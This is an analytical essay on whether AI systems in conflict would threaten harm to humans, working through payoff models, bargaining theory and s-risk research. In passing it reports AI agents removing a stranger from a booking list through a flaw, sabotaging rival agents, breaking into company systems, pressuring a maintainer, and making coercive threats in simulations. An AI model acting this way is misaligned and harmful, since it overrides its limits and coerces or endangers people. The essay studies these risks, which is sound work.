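# Threats to harm humans in conflicts between AI systems: what they would cost and whether they would be believed

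## What a threat against people means when the parties are AI systems

A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless that party complies with a demand. Game theorists and scholars of war have written about threats for decades, mostly threats between states or between criminals and their victims. A smaller and more recent body of work considers threats between powerful AI systems, including the case where two systems are in conflict and only one of them cares what happens to people. The other can then try to get its way by threatening people, even though they are not its opponent.

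Whether it makes sense for an AI system to make such a threat depends on what the system would lose by carrying it out, whether the other system would have reason to believe it, and whether a threat to computers, energy or territory might work better. Almost everything written on these points is theory, based on simple payoff models and analogies with human coercion. Experiments on actual AI systems have only begun to add evidence.

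Much of the theory comes from people who worry about s-risks, or risks of suffering on a very large scale. Tobias Baumann, whose *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* contains the payoff model used below, counts threats among the sources of these risks because carrying one out could do enormous damage. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, lists extortion by powerful agents among the potentially disastrous ways AI systems could fail to cooperate. Clifton compares carrying out a threat to a war because it is wasteful for both sides. The threatener bears the direct cost of doing the harm and may also face retaliation. Clifton also expects AI systems to differ from people in how well they can commit to a course of action, rewrite themselves and predict one another, so lessons from human bargaining may not fully apply to them.

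### The parties and the outcomes

Suppose one AI system demands a large block of computing capacity that another controls, and threatens to seriously harm a city's population if the other refuses.

The system that makes this threat is an *indifferent AI*, which places no value, positive or negative, on what happens to people for their own sake. It may still have a practical reason not to harm them, for instance if they keep its power stations running. The system that receives the threat is a *human-protecting AI*, which counts harm to people as a loss in itself. It may value other things too, and the definition doesn't specify how much it values people relative to those things. Both are idealised types, and a real system could easily fall somewhere between them.

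The indifferent AI is the threatener, and the human-protecting AI is the target, because the threatener wants to change its decision. The people of the city are neither. The threatener demands nothing from them, so they cannot end the threat by giving in. In a companion post, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann discusses a similar human case in which terrorists hold an American journalist and demand $1 million from the US government. The government is the target, but the journalist is the one who would die. He also describes a case in which the target is also the person who would be killed. An AI system tells an engineer to connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him if it later takes over the world without his help.

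The separation matters because harm to the city affects the target only through the target's values. The engineer stands to lose his own life. The human-protecting AI need not lose any hardware or energy if the city suffers, but it counts the suffering itself as a loss. If the same message had gone to a second indifferent AI with no practical use for the city, that AI would have had no reason to hand over anything.

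Baumann's model has three outcomes: the target complies, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, or nothing happens. The last outcome is a simplification because it combines two cases, one in which nobody makes a threat and one in which the threatener backs down after a refusal. A threatener that backs down may find it harder to threaten anyone again. Baumann acknowledges that he also leaves out the effort and resources needed to prepare and make a threat.

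For the threatener, compliance is the best outcome and carrying out the threat is the worst. For the target, the best outcome is that nothing happens, followed by compliance, then the harm. So once the target has refused, the threatener would do better to walk away than to follow through, unless it has committed itself beforehand.

All gains and losses in the model are relative to the outcome in which nothing happens, so a good deal depends on how that outcome is defined. Baumann observes that extortion has the same payoff structure as ordinary bargaining, since in both cases the parties agree on terms that spare them something worse. The two differ in the default, which is roughly what each party would have done if it had pursued its own interests. Suppose the indifferent AI was already going to clear the city to make room for its own construction, and offers to build elsewhere in return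 for the computing capacity. The target may hate the offer but is better off with it than without it, so the exchange is closer to a trade. In the example as first described, the exchange is extortion because the indifferent AI would otherwise have left the city alone.

### Baumann's three ratios

In Baumann's example, two people, Alice and Bob, own $10,000 each and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

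| Outcome | Alice ends with | Bob ends with | Change for Alice | Change for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| (b) Nothing happens | $10,000 | $10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 | −$500 | −$10,000 |

Write a₁, b₁ and c₁ for what the threatener has in each outcome, and a₂, b₂ and c₂ for the target.

**The threatener's ratio** divides what the threatener can gain by what it can lose:

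r₁ = (a₁ − b₁) / (b₁ − c₁) = 1,000 / 500 = 2

(Baumann's post has a stray minus sign in front of the fraction, which would give −2. His worked figure is 2.)

The ratio determines how likely Bob must be to pay before Alice can expect to gain from threatening him. Suppose Alice will certainly press the button if Bob refuses, and let p be the chance that he pays. She gains on average if p × 1,000 is more than (1 − p) × 500, so p must exceed one third. In general, p must exceed 1 / (1 + r₁). If the button cost Alice $5,000 instead of $500, r₁ would fall to 0.2, and p would have to exceed five sixths.

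**The target's ratio** divides what the target loses by complying by the further loss it suffers if it refuses and the threatener follows through:

r₂ = (b₂ − a₂) / (a₂ − c₂) = 1,000 / 9,000 ≈ 0.11

A low r₂ favours Alice here. If she asked for only $10, r₂ would be about 0.001, and Bob might pay just to be rid of the risk. If she asked for $9,000, r₂ would be 9. Paying would then be nearly as bad for Bob as the button, so he would have little reason to pay.

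**The threat ratio**, which is Baumann's own name for it, divides the harm to the target by the cost to the threatener of inflicting it:

t = (b₂ − c₂) / (b₁ − c₁) = 10,000 / 500 = 20

Baumann's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if r₁ is above 1, r₂ is below 1 and t is above 1. His example of a case that fails this test is the Cold War, when neither superpower could sensibly demand money under threat of a nuclear strike. The harm would have been vast compared with the sum demanded, but the other side could strike back, and expected retaliation is part of the cost of carrying out a threat. Baumann does not try to prove the rule, but the cut-off of 1 does have a meaning for the threatener's ratio, where it marks the point at which the threatener needs an even chance of success. A threatener with a ratio of 0.8 could still come out ahead, but it would have to be more confident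 that the target will give in.

The threat ratio is harder to justify than the other two. Each of those compares two amounts for the same party, so the unit cancels, but the threat ratio compares Bob's loss with Alice's. A utility function, the numerical scale on which an agent ranks outcomes, has no natural zero or unit. Baumann relies on this freedom when he sets the value of "nothing happens" to zero for both parties, but the unit remains arbitrary. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by a hundred leaves her preferences unchanged and r₁ at 2, but it lowers t from 20 to 0.2, so a threat that passed the rule of thumb now fails it. This problem is easy to miss because Alice and Bob both count in dollars.

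Even in dollars, the threat ratio t adds little to r₁ and r₂. Whenever Alice gains exactly what Bob pays, as she does here, t = r₁ × (1 + 1/r₂), which in this case is 2 × 10 = 20. If r₁ is above 1 and r₂ is below 1, t has to be above 2, so it always meets its condition when the other two ratios meet theirs. Baumann illustrates a poor threat ratio with a button that would destroy all of Alice's own money along with Bob's, so that t = 1. But that button also lowers r₁ to 0.1, which is enough to rule out the threat.

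The threat ratio does help in thinking about size. If a threatener can make its threat larger or smaller at proportional cost, t stays fixed while the other ratios change. A button that destroyed half of Bob's money for $250 would still have t = 20. Alice's ratio would improve to 4, because she risks less, and Bob's would rise from 0.11 to 0.25, because he has less to fear. A threatener that can choose the size therefore faces a trade-off, and Baumann concludes that it would not necessarily pick the largest threat available. The indifferent AI, for example, might threaten one district rather than the whole city.

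The two AI systems' losses have no common unit. The threatener would count its losses in equipment, time and missed opportunities, while the target's largest loss would be the harm to people. Both could be converted into computing capacity by estimating how much each system would give up to avoid the outcome, but the result would depend partly on how much capacity the target has. The claim that a threat against the city would "hurt the target more than the threatener" therefore needs some care. It is safer to compare each system's possible losses with its own possible gains.

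### When the target should comply

The model also yields a simple rule for the target. Let q be the probability, as the target sees it, that a refusal will bring the threatened harm. The target does better on average by complying if

q × (harm if the threatener follows through) > cost of the demand

For Bob, the harm is $10,000 and the demand is $1,000, so he should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice will press the button. If the demand were $9,000, the threshold would be 90%, and if it were $10, the threshold would be 0.1%. The threshold equals r₂ / (1 + r₂), where r₂ is the target's ratio, so a ratio of 1 again corresponds to even odds.

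By the same arithmetic, the more an AI system cares about people, the less convincing a threat against them has to be, which is why the city example attracts attention. Suppose the human-protecting AI counts the harm to the city as a thousand times worse than the loss of the computing capacity (an invented figure, but any large number would illustrate the point). Under the rule, it should hand over the capacity if it sees more than one chance in a thousand that the threat is real. It should therefore give in even if it is almost sure that the threatener is bluffing.

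The rule leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes that complying prevents the harm, which the target might doubt. It also requires an accurate estimate of what the target would lose by complying, which may be much more than it seems. A human-protecting AI presumably uses some of its computing capacity to protect people, so giving up that capacity could put lives at risk elsewhere or leave the system weaker when the next threat comes.

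Baumann points out that giving in can cost far more than the sum demanded, because it encourages others to make similar threats. If Bob expects that paying once will bring four more demands for $1,000, all of which he would also meet, the total price is $5,000 and his threshold rises from 10% to 50%. With nine more demands, the price is $10,000, as much as the button would destroy, so no probability makes paying worthwhile. This could explain why some governments refuse to pay ransoms even when they believe the kidnappers and value the hostage's life at far more than the money. Baumann thinks never paying is the better policy, but that this depends on a country's circumstances, and one with less international prestige to protect might reasonably pay.

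The rule also takes the target's belief as given. The Alice and Bob story doesn't explain where the 10% comes from, but when the parties are AI systems, much of the disagreement is about what would lead the target to believe the threat.

### Why the question comes up now

No AI system today can fight another over a city. But AI agents, which are systems that use software and the internet to carry out tasks on their own, already do things that sometimes disadvantage other people. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class. The agent found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it used this flaw to remove a stranger from the list.

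Agents also increasingly meet other agents. According to *Agents of Chaos*, Moltbook, a social platform open only to AI agents, had 2.6 million of them registered within its first weeks. When agents' goals clash, they can end up sabotaging each other. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same model had to convert one program on a shared machine into three different programming languages. None of them knew at the start that the others were there. They soon began to disable each other's accounts and kill each other's processes. Some runs ended in a truce, and others ended when one agent locked the rest out. This was direct sabotage rather than coercion by threat, and an agent that can lock its rival out has no need to threaten it.

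As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an AI system threatening another with harm to real people. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses three prominent real-world cases from the preceding year. In the first, OpenAI agents coordinated to break into another company's systems. In the second, Anthropic agents pressured a human software maintainer, and in the third, a hacking group divided an espionage campaign among several copies of Claude. None of them involved such a threat, but three cases are a small sample, and a threat between two agents could easily go unreported.

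The nearest examples come from simulations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's testing, describes a simulated market in which AI agents ran competing vending-machine businesses. An earlier version of the model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies to dictate its prices. This was a real threat from one AI system to another, but it put vending-machine stock at risk, not people.

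A closer case comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a series of crisis games. In one game, a contest over resources with a deadline, Google's Gemini 3 Flash told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to cease all operations or face a full nuclear launch against its "population centers". As in the city example, one AI system made a demand, a second had to decide whether to comply, and a population that had no say would have suffered if the threat had been carried out. But the population was fictional, and both models were playing roles in a game that offered such threats as moves.

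## The view that indifference to people gives an AI a cheap and strong threat

An AI that doesn't care what happens to people may have an advantage over one that does, because it can threaten something its opponent values and lose little itself. This view grew out of a more hopeful argument. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considered a future in which people control part of the world's resources with the help of aligned AI (AI that tries to do what they want), while unaligned AI systems control the rest. He asked whether the people could keep their share.

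### The strategy-stealing assumption and three ways it could fail

The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain about as much influence. Christiano means flexible influence, such as money or computing capacity, which its owners can later use however they like. If the unaligned AI buys data centres and rents them out, an aligned AI can do the same and pass the profits to people. If the assumption holds, people who start with 99% of the resources should end up with about 99% of the influence.

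The name "strategy stealing" comes from a proof about certain symmetric board games. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use the same method, so both would win, which is impossible. Christiano's much looser version draws on a result by Jessica Taylor about games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so whatever one player loses, another gains. Threats don't fit that description well, because carrying one out destroys value that nobody else receives.

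Christiano treats the assumption as a reasonable starting point and lists eleven ways it could fail, three of which bear directly on threats against people.

The most obvious source of such a threat is *human fragility*. Disease can kill people, and they need food, clean air and working ecosystems. An AI that cares only about making paperclips, the standard example of a goal unrelated to human welfare, needs none of these itself, so it can threaten to start a plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on. Joe Carlsmith, in the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), also names the need to protect "frail biological humans" as a possible weakness of good values. He separates the labour that serves a set of values from the things those values are about, and gives the example of a parent who hires a security guard. Hiring a better guard doesn't make the child any less fragile. Similarly, an AI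 that protects humans could match its rival in planning, speed and weaponry and still have to defend people who are easy to harm.

In *value-sensitive bargaining*, the terms two parties settle on depend on what each wants and fears, as well as on what each controls. Two AI systems with identical hardware could get very different shares because one of them can, at little loss to itself, do something the other dreads.

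Recklessness is an advantage in taking risks. Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1% of the world, and a dangerous project would win it another 5% but has a one in ten chance of destroying everything. Its expected share rises from 1% to 5.4%. If the holders of the other 99% took the same risk, they could gain at most the last 1%, and their expected share would fall from 99% to 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a large, careful party might not copy a small, careless one. An AI that gives no weight to human deaths would accept such risks even more readily.

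Christiano considered one of the milder of the eleven failures to be that people care about the present as well as the distant future. He thought this might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic picture. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of what the future might hold. In the same discussion, Christiano was "particularly concerned" that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which could happen without any threat.

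### One per cent against ninety-nine

In Christiano's example, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. To put this into Baumann's model, suppose that each side values an outcome in proportion to the share of the world it gets, with the whole world worth 100 and a destroyed world worth 0.

| Outcome | Threatener has | Target has |
|---|---|---|
| The target complies | 50 | 50 |
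| Nothing happens | 1 | 99 |
| The threatener destroys the world | 0 | 0 |

The threatener could gain 49 and lose 1, so its ratio r₁ is 49. The target would lose 49 by complying, and 50 more than that if it refused and the threatener followed through, so r₂ is 0.98. The threat ratio t is 99. All three conditions in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* therefore hold, though the condition on r₂ is only narrowly met.

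Even so, complying is better for the target on average only if it puts the chance that the threat will be carried out above 49/99, or about one half. A threatener that really would follow through needs only a 2% chance that the target will give in for the threat to be worth trying. So the minority could have good reason to make the threat while the majority has equally good reason to refuse, and the world ends if both act accordingly.

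A smaller demand changes both figures:

| Share demanded | Target should comply if it puts the chance of execution above | Threatener gains on average if the chance of compliance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 25% | 24% | 4% |
| 50% | 49% | 2% |

A demand for half the world is close to the limit under Baumann's rule of thumb, because r₂ exceeds 1 if the threatener asks for more than 50.5%. A threatener that doubts it will be believed would do better to ask for 10%, which the target should hand over even if it thinks the threat is probably a bluff.

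None of these ratios shows whether the threatener would carry out the threat. After a refusal, it would still do better to drop the threat and settle for its 1%. Having little to lose makes the threat attractive to issue but doesn't by itself give the target a reason to believe it. Here the target would have to be quite confident that the threat would be carried out before giving in.

Christiano's threatener would destroy its own share along with everyone else's, but an indifferent AI might be able to kill people and leave its own computers untouched. Its direct loss would be close to zero, and r₁ and t would become enormous. The target's threshold would stay at 49/99 if losing the people left the target with nothing it valued. A smaller loss can therefore help the threatener only by making the target think it is more likely to carry out the threat. Even a threatener that would lose nothing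 would still need a reason to carry it out.

The threshold does fall if the threatener can do something that the target considers worse than destruction. Suppose the threatened suffering is so great that the target values it at −900 on the same scale. Refusal could then leave the target 999 points worse off, and the threshold for giving up half the world drops to 49/999, or about 5%. The worst threats therefore need the least credibility, which is one reason they worry people who study s-risks.

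The example also assumes that a group with 1% of the world's resources could destroy the whole world. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk suggested that speculative physics might allow something like this unless somebody polices every part of space. With more ordinary means, a small actor might not be able to do nearly as much damage. A threat to harm a city would presumably take fewer resources to carry out than a threat to destroy the world.

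### Why the target cannot make the same threat

If strategy-stealing worked here, the human-protecting AI could simply respond to the indifferent AI's threats against people with its own.

Suppose an AI that wants to protect people copies the threat, telling its indifferent opponent that it will harm the city unless the opponent hands over a block of computing capacity. Even if the opponent were certain that the harm would follow, it would have no reason to comply unless it had some practical use for the people. Carrying out the threat would also inflict on the human-protecting AI the loss it most wants to avoid.

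The human-protecting AI would have to threaten something its opponent values, and Christiano notes that machine values depend on infrastructure. But that is a different threat from one against people, with its own drawbacks and chances of success.

A difference in size can also keep one side from copying the other's threat, even when both would mind the harm. If the 99% in Christiano's example threatened to destroy the world unless they got the last 1%, they would be risking 99 to gain 1, so the threat would be worth making only if it had a better than 99% chance of success. They could split into ninety-nine groups, each as small as the original threatener, but they couldn't all demand half the world and get it.

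In questioning the assumption, Wei Dai pointed out that a claim about capturing influence is different from a claim that this influence will lead to an acceptable outcome, and that people easily confuse the two. The distinction matters for threats against people. Suppose the human-protecting AI refuses to give in, the indifferent AI kills the city's population, and neither side loses any computers. Their relative flexible influence is unchanged, but the human-protecting AI has lost most of what it was trying to protect.

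Carlsmith also distinguishes competition that leaves everyone worse off from competition that puts good values at a disadvantage. In an arms race, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals, so a reliable agreement could help them both. But it might not help against a rival that likes building weapons. Threats against people share features of both kinds of competition. Carrying one out normally leaves both parties worse off, so both have a reason to make a deal. The deal may still be bad for the party that cares about people, because it has more to fear if the talks fail.

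Steven Byrnes makes a broader version of the argument in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021). He expects that developers could easily produce misaligned AGIs, meaning systems with human-level general abilities and goals that people don't want. These systems would have "asymmetric superpowers", such as the ability to steal resources, spread lies, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. They might also have a head start and be able to hide their existence. Byrnes concludes that things could go very badly for humanity even if some people later build aligned systems.

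That conclusion rests on an imagined scenario, and it concerns harm more than threats. A misaligned system might cause a blackout to disable its opponents without demanding anything. Some of the abilities on the list would help it coerce a human-protecting AI, but others would make coercion harder. A system that wants to keep its existence secret can't easily issue threats, and one with a reputation for lying may struggle to convince anyone that its threats are sincere.

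### Why some researchers rank these threats among the gravest risks

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches s-risks, considers several risks of agents deliberately causing great suffering to be among the largest s-risks in expectation, meaning when both severity and likelihood are taken into account. A threatener chooses its threat for the effect on the target and may choose something terrible, so the severity is easy to accept. It is harder to see why such outcomes would be likely, because two highly intelligent systems ought to see that carrying out a threat is wasteful and find some way to avoid it.

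The group gives several reasons why they might not. Each system may be unsure how determined the other is, and each has an incentive to exaggerate its own determination. They may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement, or they may commit themselves to demands that can't both be met. One may also wrongly conclude that the other has broken a deal, much as a Soviet warning system once falsely reported an American nuclear launch. All of this could happen between two AI systems that faithfully serve their owners. A system may also have no interest in finding an agreement, or may want to harm others as an end in itself.

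More intelligence wouldn't necessarily solve these problems. As the Center on Long-Term Risk observes, the available data may fit many different models of how another agent thinks, especially when that agent is trying to hide something. The 1% threatener, for example, might believe that the target sees a 70% chance that the threat will be carried out, and so expect it to comply. If the target actually sees a 30% chance, it will refuse. If the threatener has already bound itself to follow through, it will then do so, although both would have preferred almost any other outcome.

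*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a newer document from the same group, gives an invented example of how this could end. Two agents are negotiating over the values of the AI system that will succeed them. One agent's program demands 50% of what is at stake, and the other's demands 80%. Because the demands are incompatible, the second agent triggers a doomsday device. If a threat succeeds, the target loses whatever it gives up. The catastrophe, as in this example, comes when a threat fails and the threatener carries it out anyway.

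The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that some very smart people disagree about how likely such conflicts are. In its overview, it assumes the probability is high enough to justify concern and does not argue for this at length. It also says the case for working on conflict is clearer for people who give special weight to preventing suffering. Someone who cares equally about creating happiness may find other risks more pressing.

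Outside this group, recent writing tends to mention threats as one danger among several. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss whether a minority that wants to do good could bargain for a much better future, and they treat extortion as something that could cancel or reverse the gains. A minority that cares intensely about something can trade for changes that require little sacrifice from others, but the others can just as easily threaten to spoil it. Carlsmith is most worried by what he calls "locust-like" value systems, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources. Such a system could win by expanding faster than its rivals, even if it never threatened anyone.

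*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) warns that AI could make coercion and extortion easier, more widespread and harder to detect if its ability to attack computer systems improves faster than the ability to defend them. This warning is a forecast from trends in hacking and surveillance, and it supports the claim that threats may become easier to make more than the claim that people are the best thing to threaten. The paper also notes that an agent might bind itself to carry out threats or to never give in to them. Its example of a threat against a person is the exposure of private information, and its example of a threat against an AI system is a hack that limits the system's resources or ability to operate.

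## The view that the threat would be empty

On this view, threats against people are empty because once the target has refused, even Christiano's 1% threatener would do better to back down. An indifferent AI might lose little by harming a city, but it would also gain nothing, so a target that knows this can refuse.

### Working backwards from a refusal

Baumann's model treats dropping a threat as the same outcome as never making one, but it helps to separate the two. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the computing capacity in the city example is worth 10 to each system, that harming the city would leave the threatener worse off by 1, and that the target again considers the harm a thousand times worse than losing the capacity.

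| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target complies | +10 | −10 |
| Threat, refusal, and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, refusal, and the threatener harms the city | −1 | −10,000 |

Game theorists solve a game like this from the end, a method they call backward induction. The threatener moves last. If the target has refused, the threatener must choose between payoffs of 0 and −1, so it leaves the city alone. The target can predict this. It would lose 10 by complying and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. The threatener can foresee the refusal, so if making the threat would lose it anything, such as a useful trading partner, it doesn't make the threat.

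On this view, the size of the harm doesn't matter. Even if the target cared about the city a million times more than about its computers, it would still refuse, because it sees zero probability that the harm would follow.

The game has a second solution, in which the threatener plans to harm the city after any refusal and the target complies. This pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone, but it holds only because the target never tests the threat. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfection, under which a plan must still make sense at every point the game could reach. The plan to harm the city fails this standard because carrying it out would not make sense after a refusal. Clifton's research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation applies the standard to AI systems and concludes that rational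 agents who meet only once would never carry out threats, because the threats would not be credible.

The agenda also describes when the conclusion fails. A threatener that expects to meet the same target again can build a reputation by carrying out its threats, and one that has bound itself in advance can't back down after a refusal. An AI might also have learned human bargaining habits. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. People typically reject splits they find unfair, even though rejecting costs them money. Carrying out a threat after a refusal has the same structure, so an AI with these habits might do it too.

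### How much doubt the argument can bear

Selten also studied a case in which the threat is against a third person. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) describes and extends his 1976 game. A kidnapper demands a ransom, the hostage's family offers all or part of it, and the kidnapper then releases or kills the hostage. Killing the hostage forfeits the money and can only bring a heavier punishment, so a rational kidnapper would release the hostage even without a ransom, and a family that was sure of this would pay nothing.

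To explain why anyone pays, Selten added a chance that the kidnapper kills against his own interest. The chance is *a* if the family offers nothing, and it falls steadily to zero as the offer approaches the full demand. The largest demand that the family will then meet in full is

D = a / (1 + a) × W / (1 − q)

where W is the family's loss if the hostage dies and q is the chance that the police catch the kidnapper and recover the ransom. If *a* is zero, so is the ransom.

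The formula also applies to the city. If nobody could recover the computing capacity, q is zero, and W is 10,000. The target would hand over capacity worth 10 if *a* were even slightly above 0.1%. If *a* were 1%, the threatener could ask for about 99. The backward induction is valid, but the target can rely on it only if the target is almost certain that the threatener won't act against its own interest. The more the target cares about people, the more certain it has to be.

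The result also depends on harm being the worse option for the threatener after a refusal. Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on whether the hostage is killed or released, and find that killing can be rational if the police are more likely to catch a kidnapper who releases the hostage. An AI might likewise have a practical reason to harm people if survivors could help locate its machines.

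### What indifference removes

Indifference to people removes an AI's reluctance to hurt them, but it also removes the motive. An AI that cares only about paperclips has no more wish to harm a city than to damage an empty stretch of desert, and any machine it used in an attack would be unavailable for making paperclips.

An AI that wanted people to suffer could make a believable threat, but the target would have little reason to comply. Suppose the AI values the harm to the city at 3. It would gain 2 by carrying out the threat after a refusal, so the target could no longer expect it to back down. But it would gain the same 2 after the target complied, so the target couldn't believe a promise to spare the city.

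*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines spite as a wish to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Its examples include a general wish to harm others, hostility towards a particular group, and vengefulness towards agents that seem to have done wrong. Vengefulness would suit a threatener best, because a system that regards refusal as a wrong would want to do harm after a refusal but not after compliance.

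This definition also exposes a gap in the argument from indifference. An AI can be indifferent to people and still be spiteful towards the AI that protects them, in which case harming people is a way to hurt its rival. So even if the target knows that an AI is indifferent to people, it can't conclude that the threat is empty without also knowing how that AI feels about the target itself.

Macé and colleagues suggest several ways training could produce spite. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest against the others, an agent can improve its chances by lowering its rivals' scores, and it might come to value doing so. An AI that learns from people who retaliate even when it harms them might learn to do the same. Spite could also persist because other agents give way to one they believe will accept large losses in a fight. These mechanisms are theoretical rather than observed in trained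 systems, but they give some reason to doubt that an AI with goals its developers didn't intend would be purely indifferent.

### A target known to refuse

The target's character could also make a threat pointless. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI might change its own goals to resist blackmail. If potential blackmailers believed that it would never give in, even to threats it found credible, they would probably leave it alone. A public promise never to give in could have a similar effect because, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, the target would lose credibility by breaking its word.

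*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers a more general basis for refusing. Ordinary causal reasoning considers what an agent's action will cause, while their theory considers what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave a certain answer, including the effect on anyone who predicted that answer. A blackmailer makes such a prediction when choosing a victim. An agent that follows the theory refuses to pay, so a blackmailer who can foresee this has no reason to threaten it.

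The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that agents known to refuse would face fewer threats, but he denies that this makes refusal the right response to a threat that has already arrived. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face such a choice again. Schwarz thinks that person should obviously pay, since avoiding the blackmail is no longer an option. The objection is even stronger when the loss is a city. Schwarz adds that pride could give a target the same protection from threats, because a target that would rather suffer alongside the blackmailer than submit would want to refuse.

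A policy of refusing threats also needs a definition of a threat, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* shows how hard it is to define one. Two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. One has given itself goals that make anything below $80 unacceptable. If both insist on $80, neither gets anything. Insisting on $80 looks close to blackmail, but it's unclear how it differs from holding out for $50, or from a barista refusing to hand over a coffee without payment.

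Threats would still be useful if a threatener could predict its target exactly. According to a footnote in *Research priorities for preventing threats*, such a threatener would make a threat only when the target was going to give in, so every threat would succeed and it would never have to carry one out.

### Why both sides would usually prefer a settlement

A second argument against carrying out threats comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when both could have reached the same result without the destruction. Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between AI systems and humanity in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. The model works the same way for two AI systems.

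Suppose two systems both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 10. Fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side between 40 and 60. In general, if A wins with probability p, and A and B would lose c_A and c_B by fighting, as fractions of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of that range is the combined loss, c_A + c_B, so there is more room for a deal when fighting is more wasteful.

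Fearon makes three assumptions. The first is that there is a true probability that each side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The second is that neither side likes gambling so much that it prefers an even chance of everything to a certain half. The third is that the sides can divide the prize, or make up for an uneven division with payments or concessions elsewhere. Fearon thinks that states can usually do this in principle, and notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Computing capacity is easier to divide than a throne, so the third assumption looks fairly safe for AI systems. The argument also assumes that nobody enjoys fighting "for its own sake", but a spiteful AI might.

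The model predicts that fights will be rare. It doesn't predict that the ability to fight is worthless, because each side's share depends on what a fight would do to it. Suppose a fight would kill many people, which raises the human-protecting AI's cost from 10 to 30 and leaves the indifferent AI's unchanged or lower:

| Cost to the indifferent AI | Cost to the human-protecting AI | Indifferent AI's share in a settlement | Midpoint |
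|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 40 to 60 | 50 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 to 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 48 to 80 | 64 |

The model does not determine where in the range the two will settle, but if they divide the savings equally, the result is the midpoint. The human-protecting AI gives up 14 more in the last row than in the first, although nobody in the city is harmed. An observer who counted only the threats that AI systems carried out would miss this loss.

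This result doesn't apply directly to the original threat against the city. In Fearon's model, each side would fight if the other offered too little, because fighting brings an even chance of the whole prize. Harming the city wins no prize. The model therefore supports the credibility of a threat to fight for the computing capacity in a way that would kill many people, but not of a threat to kill people for no gain, which still fails by backward induction. An indifferent AI's threat is more believable when the deaths would be a by-product of a fight it would be willing to have anyway.

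### Why capable AI systems might still fight

Goldstein concludes that the bargaining model gives no strong reason to expect peace between AI and humanity, because the conditions for a deal may not hold. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton reaches a similar view about highly capable AI systems. He traces costly conflict to private information, an inability to make binding agreements, or a failure to coordinate.

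Private information can make a fight worth risking. Suppose the indifferent AI doesn't know whether a fight would cost its opponent 10 or 30, because it doesn't know how much the opponent cares about people. It can demand 60, which either kind of opponent would accept, or 80, which only an opponent facing the higher cost would accept. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the cost is 30, demanding 80 brings it 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 on average. That is better than a certain 60, so it takes a 30% risk of a fight. DiGiovanni argues more generally, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, that agents may find the risk of conflict worthwhile beforehand, even if they all regret the conflict afterwards.

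Honesty could prevent this fight, but neither side has much reason to be honest. The human-protecting AI would like to hide how much it cares about people, and a merely indifferent AI would like to pass for a vengeful one. Clifton notes that AI systems might have better ways than people to prove what they are like. They could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the two sides need for a deal. In some settings, the ability to prove such things is enough to make both sides disclose everything, because silence looks like weakness. If an AI refused to show that it was vengeful, its rival could infer that it was probably bluffing. But disclosure may expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit, and a very complex system's willingness to fight may be too hard to verify.

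An agreement can also fail because it changes the balance of power. Goldstein gives the example of strategically valuable territory, which makes whoever holds it stronger in the next dispute. Computing capacity does the same, and an indifferent AI that gains a large block of it may be unable to convince its target that it won't demand more. The target might then prefer to fight while the odds are still even.

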